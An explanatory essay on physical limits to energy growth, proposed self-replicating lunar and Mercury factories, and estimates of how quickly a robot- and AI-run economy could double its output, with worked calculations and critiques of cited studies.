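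Solar panels add some heat because they are usually darker than whatever they cover. If a patch of ground receives 100 watts of sunlight and reflects 30, it absorbs 70. Covering it with a panel that reflects only 10 raises the amount absorbed to 90. If the panel converts 20 watts into electricity, Earth gains 20 watts of heat for 20 watts of power. A fusion or coal plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 50 watts of heat for the same output.

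Balbi and Lingam's own figure is more favourable to solar power. They calculate that a perfectly black panel on average ground adds only 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power. This assumes that the panel converts all the light it absorbs, and they describe it as a lower bound. A panel also adds more heat on bright desert sand than on dark rock, and one floating on the sea, which reflects very little, may add almost none.

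Capturing all the sunlight that reaches Earth would warm the surface by about 27 K, because black panels covering the whole planet would absorb the 30% that Earth now reflects. Land would run out much earlier. Naudé cites an estimate by the physicist Tom Murphy that, if energy use grew by 1.8% a year, panels would have to cover all land within 250 to 300 years.

Engineers might offset some of the heat by making other ground more reflective, so that Earth absorbed less sunlight. None of these calculations includes that option. It could delay the warming, but here too the delay would grow only with the logarithm of the factor by which heat was reduced. Cutting the heat from each unit of energy by nine-tenths would delay any given warming by 77 years at 3% growth, and by only 15 years at 15%.

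### Beyond Earth

The Sun gives out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as Earth intercepts. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine a swarm of orbiting collectors capturing the Sun's entire output. Exponential growth at 15% a year would cover even this range in 31 doublings, or 143 years.

Solar power sent to Earth from space would face the same waste-heat limit as fusion, because it adds heat that Earth would not otherwise have received (Pueyo, 2018, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*). A civilisation that wanted to use much more energy than Earth can shed as heat would have to use it elsewhere, on machines with their own radiators.

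Going on to other stars changes the kind of growth that is possible. Suppose a civilisation occupies a sphere of radius R and its frontier moves outward at speed v. The number of stars inside, and so the energy available, is proportional to R³. The energy supply then grows at a rate

g = 3v / R

Nothing travels faster than light, so v cannot exceed c, the speed of light, and g cannot exceed 3c / R. This maximum falls as the sphere grows. Growth at 1% a year can continue only until the radius reaches 300 light-years. At 3% the limit is 100 light-years, and at 15% it is 20. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply that a sphere with a radius of 20 light-years has the output of about 130 Suns.

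From then on, the energy within a frontier moving at the speed of light grows with the cube of time, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. A civilisation that had sustained growth of 15% a year until it reached a radius of 20 light-years would have a radius of 120 light-years a century later, and could then grow by at most 2.5% a year. Exponential growth at any steady rate eventually exceeds cubic growth, so a better engine or a denser patch of stars could only delay this slowdown.

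McInnes (2002) named this boundary the "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) summarises his calculation that a population starting with an Earth-sized sphere and growing by 1% a year would reach the cage after 8,000 years. If its ships travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, the cage's radius shrinks to 3 light-years, but the population reaches it only 1,400 years sooner.

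The outcome is less certain than the geometry. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes expected either a catastrophic collapse or a deliberate, coordinated end to growth. But the calculation requires neither, and the civilisation could keep expanding as fast as its frontier allowed, a little more slowly each year. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* takes the milder view that such "doomsday" dates mark a transition to a new pattern of growth.

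Even cubic growth ends on the largest scale, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and sufficiently distant galaxies recede from us faster than light. *Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023) finds that a civilisation could therefore never finish settling a large enough region, even if it spread at light speed.

### Would the ceilings prevent very fast growth?

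Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource limit must bind eventually, but doubt that it would do so soon enough to stop the world economy from growing by 30% a year. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Land is a tighter limit, because cities and other built-up areas already cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and so could expand only about 70-fold.

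The paper's energy figures are too cautious. It puts incoming sunlight at 44,000 terawatts, a quarter of the usual value, and energy use at 40 terawatts, about twice the usual value. Correcting both raises the room for growth from roughly 1,100-fold to 8,600-fold, which strengthens its argument.

They also consider how often new bottlenecks have appeared in the past. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since farming began, and one major new bottleneck, population growth, has emerged in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up by a further order of magnitude. After looking at energy, land and capital one by one, they lower this estimate and judge it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. The 40% is based on only one previous case, so the specific figures for energy and land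 deserve more weight.

Physical limits on energy use seem to leave room for very fast growth to begin. Energy use could rise sixtyfold, enough to transform the economy, before waste heat rivalled today's greenhouse effect. But if total energy use grew by 15% a year from 2026, waste heat from fuel or fusion could warm the planet by 6 K by about 2068, and energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth by about 2087.

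Growth at the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu consider would get there even sooner. If energy use kept pace with output, it would rise sixtyfold in 16 years and reach the 6 K level in 24. Efficiency gains at recent rates would offset little of this growth. The IEA reports that the energy needed per unit of world output fell by nearly 2% in 2025. Pueyo similarly expected that superintelligence would probably loosen the limits on energy at first, but that faster growth could soon use up the gain.

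These ceilings therefore allow an industrial explosion on Earth, but not a long one. It could last two or three decades with growth of 30% a year, and perhaps four at 15%, before it had to slow down, become far less dependent on energy or move most of its machines off the planet.

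## Designs for factories that copy themselves in space

An economy that outgrew Earth's capacity to shed heat would have to build most of its new machines in space, because launching them all from Earth would take an enormous number of rockets. Engineers have proposed sending a small factory that would use local rock and sunlight to build more factories. Their designs range from a 100-tonne plant on the Moon to a project that would use up the planet Mercury.

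### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way for a machine to copy itself. The machine carries its instructions on a tape and uses the tape twice, once to build from and once to copy. Because the tape is copied directly, it doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an old argument that no machine can copy itself because its description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

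Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain how it would work. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks one up, checks whether it is the part the tape calls for, and throws it back if not. When it has found the right parts and joined them into a new machine, it copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches the new machine on. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the building step as

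I_b + M_a → M_b

which means that machine *a*, given the instructions for *b*, makes *b*. If the instructions describe *a* itself, the product is a second *a* that lacks only a tape.

Von Neumann described this mechanical version only informally. His proof concerns an abstract grid in which every square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern of squares could build any pattern made of the same squares, including itself, so self-copying involves no logical contradiction.

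The proof covers little of what makes a factory hard to build. It assumes a sea of identical, finished parts that are readily available, and the more those parts already contain, the less the copying achieves. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise complete copy of itself would be reproducing in a trivial sense. A real factory must make its parts from rock, find the energy to do so, and maintain its precision. If each new machine tool were slightly less accurate than the one that made it, the errors would add up over the generations until the parts no longer fitted.

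### NASA's lunar seed factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara tried to work out the missing engineering details. Its team on self-copying systems designed a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much.

Five paving robots would first melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would then dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul the soil to its chemical plants. The plants would separate the minerals and extract metals and other elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast the metal and basalt in moulds and trim the parts with lasers. Assembly robots would put the parts together at the factory's edge, under a growing roof of solar cells.

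| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Everything else | 3–4 | 16–36 |
| **Total** | **63–146** | **470–11,500** |

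Chemical processing uses most of the power, and its power needs are the least certain part of the estimate. The team chose a working figure of 1.7 megawatts. A roof of solar cells covering the whole disc would supply about 2.3 megawatts with the Sun overhead, assuming the 15% efficiency the team used for a related design. That would meet the working figure but supply only a fifth of the upper estimate, so a seed whose chemistry needs much more power would need a much larger roof.

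The team also chose the doubling time, picking one year as a trial value and then estimating the machinery needed to make 100 tonnes of parts in that time. This working year equals two calendar years in the growth table, presumably because solar cells are in the dark for half of each lunar month. Doubling every two calendar years means a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. After 20 calendar years, including two for setting up, there would be 512 factories making 51,200 tonnes per working year.

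Freitas and Gilbreath also give a much higher figure of more than a million tonnes for the same date. They assume that all the factories work together on each new one, so that every copy starts contributing sooner. If N factories can finish a copy in 1/N of a working year, the time to double falls from one working year to ln 2, or about 0.69, of a working year. Over 20 years, this multiplies the result by 24. It would be hard to achieve because it requires dividing the work perfectly among thousands of sites.

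Neither version accounts for machines wearing out. If 10% of the equipment failed permanently each year, the continuous growth rate would fall from 35% to 25% a year and the doubling time would rise to 2.8 years.

Ellery (2025) suggests in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that machines could build Magnox reactors, an early British nuclear design, from lunar material to keep a factory running through the night. The 1980 team had rejected a nuclear plant for a larger version of its factory because the plant would be too heavy and too difficult to copy.

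### The arithmetic of closure

Closure is the share of a self-reproducing system's parts, usually measured by mass, that the system can make from local material. The 1980 team extended the idea to energy and information. The information requirement looks easier to meet now than it did then. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Running the factory when something unexpected happens is harder, and capable AI would help most with that.

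Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies that put materials closure, the share of its own materials a factory can supply, at 90–96%. Those studies dealt with space factories that made other products, so the figures are only a rough guide to a factory that must make its own machine tools. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamins" because the system needs small amounts of them and cannot make them itself.

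Suppose a factory of mass M has closure c. Each copy then needs (1 − c)M of imports. After n doublings there are 2^n − 1 new copies, so

total imports = (1 − c) × M × (2^n − 1)

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure imports 4 tonnes per copy. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies, which need 4,092 tonnes from Earth.

| Closure | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Imports for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
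| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 100 kilograms | 102 tonnes |

At 96% closure, each tonne of imports yields 25 tonnes of factory, so early growth needs little cargo. But each doubling of the number of factories needs twice the imports of the one before, and the last doubling takes half of the 4,092 tonnes. Once rockets could carry no more, growth would stop being exponential. If they could land 100 tonnes of imports a year, the Moon would gain 25 factories a year, however many it already had.

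Higher closure requires processing more soil, because some elements are scarce on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculate that a factory could get over 90% of its mass by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery. To get all of its mass, a factory designed around 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms per kilogram of machinery. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms, or nearly 300,000 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy. They conclude that it may be cheaper to import the last 5–10%, and that a factory without imports should use only a few common elements.

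These figures cover only atoms, and a factory needs more than the right atoms to copy itself. Each part it cannot make requires a new machine, whose own parts may require further machines. On Earth this chain clearly ends, since industry as a whole makes its own equipment, but Freitas and Zachary admit that nobody knows how small an economy can be and still do this.

Electronics and bearings come last because they weigh little but take a great deal of equipment to make. A computer chip weighs a few grams, while the machines that print its circuits are heavy and need dust-free buildings, so importing chips is far cheaper than importing a chip factory until demand is very large. A ball bearing is ordinary steel, but it has to be hard, smooth and almost perfectly round. Making one takes heat treatment, measuring instruments more precise than the bearing, and grinding machines that themselves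 run on bearings.

Closure matters more the farther a factory is from Earth. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery calls near-total closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-copying machines. That is clearly true for a probe at another star, because nobody could send it chips. A lunar factory could manage with much less closure for its first few doublings.

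### Starting with crude machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes to start by landing about 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot reproduce itself, rather than a complete factory. The equipment includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station, and needs 64 kilowatts of power.

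These machines would build a cruder set from poor alloys, and the new machines would weigh 2.5 times as much for the same work. Later generations would improve, as if the Moon's industry began with the technology of the 1700s and caught up within a few decades. People on Earth would operate the robots at first, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

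With the printers running at full speed and two years per generation, the plan requires landing 41 tonnes in total and ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. Running the printers at half speed until the factory is independent reduces the landed mass to 12 tonnes, but leaves only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Metzger and colleagues estimate that launching the 12 tonnes to low Earth orbit would cost about $0.5 billion, compared with $4 billion for a 100-tonne seed. This excludes the cost of developing the machines, carrying them on to the Moon and paying the operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that the hardware and a human outpost together would take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

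The landed mass is small because the model assumes fast production. Eight printers making 0.5 kilograms an hour 70% of the time produce 24.5 tonnes a year, enough to build the heavier second set in about nine months. But commercial printers at the time made only 0.10–0.15 kilograms an hour, and running 70% of the time is possible only near the poles, where some peaks are nearly always in sunlight. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculates the output with printers at 0.1 kilograms an hour, sunlight 40% of the time and a fifth of the parts failing inspection. Output falls to 2.24 tonnes a year, and the second set would take more than eight years.

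The team recognised that printer speed was critical. They suggested printing moulds and casting most parts in them, and thought this method should easily reach one kilogram an hour. This seems reasonable for brackets and frames, though a casting still needs finishing where it must fit another part closely.

The energy figures also look low. The first set uses about 16 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of parts, roughly what aluminium smelting alone takes on Earth. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight would supply extra heat, but the 1980 team's working figure comes to about 150 megawatt-hours per tonne, and Turyshev's slower version of the Metzger plan needs 101.

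### Taking Mercury apart

The largest design is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. The paper starts with the civilisation's energy supply, a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to enclose the Sun at Mercury's distance with collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

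Their calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It assumes that collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful energy, and that a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, while the rest goes into processing the material or is lost. It also assumes that half of the material is suitable for collectors, and that making them and placing them in orbit takes five years.

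On these figures, the first square kilometre could lift enough material for about 670 more in five years. Six such rounds would be enough to enclose the Sun. They would take 30 years, close to the 31 that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate. Most of Mercury would disappear in the last four years.

This calculation shows that energy would not prevent such growth, but it includes only the collectors. The mines, refineries and launchers would also have to multiply 670-fold in five years, doubling about every six months. The lunar factory of 1980 was meant to take two years, and its designers listed its parts. For Mercury, Armstrong and Sandberg instead rely on two general assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

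Heat is another unsolved problem. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If half of that were spent in the last four years and a tenth of it ended up as heat in the ground, the surface would have to reach about 3,600 K to radiate it away, which is above iron's boiling point. The departing material could carry much of the heat off, but the launchers would have to work under those conditions. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention cooling the core as a concern.

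The swarm would then power electromagnetic launchers. In one version, they would fire about 1.5 billion probes at 80% of the speed of light, two towards each of some 760 million galaxies. Each probe would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fusion rocket and fuel for slowing down at its destination. The launches would use about six hours of the swarm's output, which gives the paper its title.

All this depends on a self-copying payload of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base that mass on an analogy with the smallest acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that use sunlight to make more acorns. But an acorn lands in soil, with air, water and a living ecosystem around it. As an upper limit, they use a 500-tonne design from 1980 that would take 500 years to copy itself. With that payload, their estimate rises from six hours to 11,400 years. They reply that this is still very short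 by cosmic standards, which is true. Their argument about galaxies therefore still holds, but the paper is a much weaker guide to how soon machines could fill the solar system.

### What engineers have built

The experiments so far have mostly made gases. MOXIE, an instrument of about 17 kilograms on NASA's Perseverance rover, made oxygen by splitting carbon dioxide from the Martian air. In 16 runs between 2021 and 2023, it produced 122 grams, roughly what a person breathes in three or four hours. It worked through changing seasons and made oxygen faster than its designers had required, but none of its parts could be made from oxygen.

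Lunar soil is a more useful raw material, because about 41% of its mass is oxygen and most of the rest is silicon and metals. In *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*, Tomaswick (2026) reports that NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources presented the first successful mass production of oxygen from simulated lunar soil by molten regolith electrolysis in July 2026. This method passes a current through melted soil, releasing oxygen and leaving metal behind. It could therefore serve as the first stage of a factory as well as a source of oxygen for breathing, although the crude mixed metal would need much more processing before it could be made into parts such as gearboxes.

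Water is scarcer. By the 1980 team's figures, a tonne of average soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 55 grams of hydrogen, enough for half a litre of water. For this reason, Metzger and colleagues planned to make plastics and rubber from polar ice. Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025* (2026) reports that researchers used concentrated light to release water from soil brought back by China's Chang'e-5 mission, then fed it straight into reactions that make oxygen and ingredients for fuel.

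The 1980 team proposed four phases of development, which make progress on self-copying easier to judge. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts. In phase B, it also assembles other products. In phase C, it gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in phase D it gets only soil.

Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a simple form of phase A in 2005. A tower of four motorised cubes built a second tower in about two and a half minutes from cubes that people supplied. The cubes were like the parts in von Neumann's sea, but very sophisticated, since each already contained its own motor and electronics. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, goes some way towards phase C. It prints many of its own plastic parts from raw filament, but its owner has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods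 and assemble the machine.

Recent work on Earth and in space has improved individual steps that a self-copying factory would need. Turyshev describes a NASA experiment on Earth in which three robots assembled a metre-scale structure from identical blocks in about 100 hours of operation. The European Space Agency has a 180-kilogram metal printer on the International Space Station and retrieved the printer's fourth sample in July 2026. NASA tried to recycle plastic into new printer material on the station, but the material did not bond properly. A factory in space would still need bearings, seals, motors, power electronics and sensors from Earth.

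Turyshev thinks that pilot plants using local resources are a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, given sustained investment, but that renewing a broad range of industrial equipment away from Earth would take further decades. Capable AI could shorten the design work considerably. But a lunar refinery would still have to run for months or years in dust and vacuum to show how fast it wears out, and a self-copying factory has to build its replacement before it wears out.

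## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

Industry on Earth can already produce everything it needs to reproduce itself except workers, whereas a factory on the Moon would have to operate without most of that industry. If AI and robots replaced the workers, how fast Earth's industry grew would depend on how quickly it could build a second set of factories, mines and power stations.

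### Three stages and two rough estimates

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides this growth into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI watches through cameras and microphones and directs each worker in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times as well run, and twice as many people would do manual jobs once AI had taken over office work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, in factories that can build more robots and factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products on the atomic scale.

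The tenfold gain happens only once. Sustained growth begins with the robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the factories' initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to control them.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves by dividing the value of their physical capital by the value they add each year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital (the note mistakenly gives billions), so they would need about two years to produce the equivalent of their capital. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to a year or less because AI might get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. This calculation ignores compounding. If every new machine were used immediately to make more, capital would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and double in 1.4 years even without the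 boost from AI. But some of the output would have to replace worn-out equipment, and the mines and power stations that supply the factories would have to double too.

The other estimate is the time a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace could do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then lower it to about one because AI would do the engineering and management cheaply. They trust this figure less, with good reason. Wages reflect how scarce workers are, so a robot's work would lose value as robots multiplied.

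### Learning curves

With fixed technology, robots would multiply at a steady rate. But most goods get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, a pattern known as a learning curve. If a robot takes half as many resources to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Suppose that the cost halves every time the number of robots, N, has doubled k times. The growth rate is then

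g = g(0) × (N / N(0))^(1/k)

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy estimate of k for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest puts it at 1 but does not give its data. Other studies give 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, about 3 for the whole economy and up to 10 for chemicals and energy. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

Growth of this kind speeds up over time. With k = 3 and an initial doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take 2.2 years and the first ten would take 3.9, compared with ten years at a steady rate. The formula gives an infinite number of robots after k / g(0), or 4.3 years, so it must fail before then. Learning curves also describe costs, and robots can become cheaper even if the concrete for their factories takes just as long to set.

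Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which a robot population could double, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison is generous to robots because both animals rely on food that is already there, whereas an automated industry would have to double its energy supply along with everything else.

### The input–output method

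Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers the whole supply chain. It uses input–output tables, which are national accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder reports that Leontief's 1945 projection of US steel demand in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The structure of the economy stayed roughly the same over that period, but an automated economy would change much more.

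Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. An industry's output can go to four uses. Other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, it becomes new equipment, or households consume it. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, and c lists what households consume. A, D and B are tables with a row for each good and a column for each industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the inputs the industry uses up, D gives the equipment it must replace each year, and B gives the equipment it must have in place. B multiplies dx/dt, the rate at which output is rising, because only extra output needs extra equipment. Binder leaves out foreign trade, so in his model the United States must also produce the goods it now imports, using American methods.

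The fastest growth comes from reinvesting everything, which means setting c to zero. If all industries grow together at rate g, then dx/dt = gx and the balance becomes

x − Ax − Dx = gBx

The left side is what remains after inputs and repairs, and the right side is the new equipment that growth requires.

### A two-industry example

A hypothetical economy has one industry that makes machines and another that puts up buildings. The machine industry needs one machine and two buildings to make one machine a year. The builders work outdoors, so they need one machine and no buildings to put up one building a year. For simplicity, nothing wears out and neither industry uses up materials. The table shows three ways to divide production.

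| Machines made per year | Buildings made per year | Machines in use | Buildings in use | Growth in machines | Growth in buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 25% | 150% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 75% | 17% |

Only the middle row can continue unchanged. In the bottom row, machines soon pile up with no buildings to put them in, and in the top row, buildings stand empty.

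No other mix can make both stocks grow by more than 50% a year. If a machine is valued at $2 and a building at $1, the machine industry holds $4 of equipment for every $2 of machines it produces in a year, and the builders hold $2 for every $1 of buildings. Each industry produces half the value of its equipment every year, so the total value of machines and buildings grows by 50% a year whatever the mix, and the two stocks cannot both grow faster than their total.

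If m is the number of machines made each year and b the number of buildings, balanced growth requires

m = g(m + b) and b = 2gm

These equations have two solutions. In one, g is 0.5 and m equals b. In the other, g is −1 and b is −2m, which would mean producing a negative number of buildings.

When a table multiplies every item in a mix by the same number, mathematicians call the mix an eigenvector and the number its eigenvalue. In the example, table B shows that producing 100 machines and 100 buildings a year requires 200 of each as equipment, so the eigenvalue is 2. The economy's equipment equals two years of output, so its growth rate is 1/2 per year.

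For the full economy, the relevant table is (I − A − D)^(−1)B, where I is the table that leaves every mix unchanged. It gives the equipment needed along the whole supply chain for each dollar of output left over for growth. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue λ of such a table has a mix in which every output is positive. As in the example, one can then choose prices at which every industry produces the same fraction of its equipment's value, 1/λ, each year, so the fastest sustainable growth rate is 1/λ. Binder inverts the equation, which makes the growth rate itself the eigenvalue and gives the same answer.

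Inputs and repairs reduce growth. If each industry in the example also used up a fifth of its own output, only 80% would be left for new equipment, and growth would fall from 50% to 40% a year.

### From free labour to realistic costs

Binder first assumes that labour costs nothing, then adds the main costs and delays one at a time. The table gives continuous growth rates per year, and each row includes the adjustments above it.

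| Adjustment | Plants run as now | Emergency use | Non-stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption by people | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In emergency use, every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, and stops only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Non-stop use means running 168 hours a week, which no real plant could manage. Before consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years under emergency use and in nine months under non-stop use. Binder expects an autonomous economy to fall between the two.

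Replacing workers with machines costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot working nearly all the time would do $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 calculations per second could match a human brain. On that estimate, a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth under emergency use drops from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. This drop is hard to reconcile with Binder's later statement that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range also spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold test covers only part of it.

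Poorer metal ores make little difference because mining is a small part of the economy, but fuel matters more. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Before accounting for delays, an all-electric economy under emergency use would grow at 0.45 a year on solar power with four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 on nuclear power. The table's 0.70 and the 0.59 derived from it are therefore too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder accepts that such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

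Construction delays reduce growth further. If capital could grow at rate a with no delay, and each new machine takes τ years to come into use, the actual growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 1 and a six-month delay, the growth rate g is 0.70. Making the machines ten times as productive raises it less than fourfold, to 2.65. The delay would also reduce the acceleration from learning curves unless construction sped up too. Binder's table assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. A six-month average corresponds to about a year of building work, because materials arrive gradually and the last of them arrive shortly before the structure is finished. If the average delay for structures were two years, growth under emergency use would be below 0.50 even with no delay for equipment.

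### Consumption and the question of buyers

People would want to consume some of the output rather than reinvest it. The last row of Binder's table accounts for this with a standard economic formula for weighing consumption now against more consumption later, which lengthens the doubling time to 2.2 years under emergency use and 1.2 years with non-stop use. These times depend on how patient people are, which can't be determined from the production tables.

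Consumers might not buy so much. Factories today make cars because people want them, and nobody needs a new car every other day. If robots had also replaced most workers, many people would have no wages to spend.

Firms would buy most of the output, rather than consumers. A mining company would buy excavators, and an excavator factory would buy steel and robots, as firms already do. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% now. The owners of this equipment could put off consumption because waiting ten years would give them hundreds of times as much to consume.

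There is also a great deal of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People without wages could share in that output only if they owned some of the machines or if governments redistributed the income. But tenfold growth takes only about 3.3 doublings, or four years at 0.59 a year, so the explosion could continue much longer only if buyers wanted more than a wealthy American's living standard.

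Binder expects rivalry between states and firms to give them reasons to keep reinvesting. If two countries start level and could grow at a rate of 0.80 a year, the one that reinvests everything will have twice the production of one that reinvests half after two years. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder also discussed why competition makes a choice to grow slowly hard to sustain. Competition is a good reason to expect at least some countries to keep reinvesting. It is weaker evidence of how many times they would want to double production, since a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at little risk.

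### Changing the shape of today's economy

The growth rates so far apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. To reach that mix, the American economy would have to raise metal production from 0.6% to 6.7% of output, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder has modelled this shift using a simpler table of 71 industries. In his model, a planner invests for the fastest possible growth but never lets consumption fall below today's level.

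Machinery and metals production doubles within months because it starts so small. Energy production doubles most slowly because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment, so Binder uses it to gauge the size of the whole economy. Under emergency use with no construction delays, energy production doubles in 2.4 years and again 1.4 years later. With half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Scrapping offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and buildings such as houses are of little use for making steel.

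The time it takes total output to double depends only weakly on the size of the initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, the United States puts 13% of its output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If the initial investment is only 0.1% of output, doubling takes about twelve years. The gap is this small because the automated sector grows exponentially, so it can make up for starting 130 times smaller by doubling a few more times.

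These times are optimistic because the planner knows in advance which industries will run short, whereas real investors would overbuild some and neglect others. But industry might already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time full automation became possible, which would shorten the times.

### Redesigning production

Factories designed for human workers spend a lot on offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that robots would not need. Removing these, and building as fast as the best current projects do, raises Binder's estimate of the growth rate under emergency use to 0.88 a year. He is more confident in this change than in his others.

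Better management would also help, but probably by much less than the threefold gain Davidson and Hadshar allow for. The most productive tenth of American plants make at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

Shorter-lived equipment offers a larger but less certain gain. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder explained that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. At a growth rate of 0.7 a year, a dollar of output ten years from now is worth less than a tenth of a cent today. Paying extra for a machine that lasts 30 years would be a mistake if a cheaper one did the same work for five years.

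Cheap robot workers could make old production methods useful again. Since 1947, American industry has saved labour by using more machinery for each unit of output, and the maximum growth rate implied by its input–output tables has more than halved. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less equipment, so with robots as workers it could be the more economical of the two.

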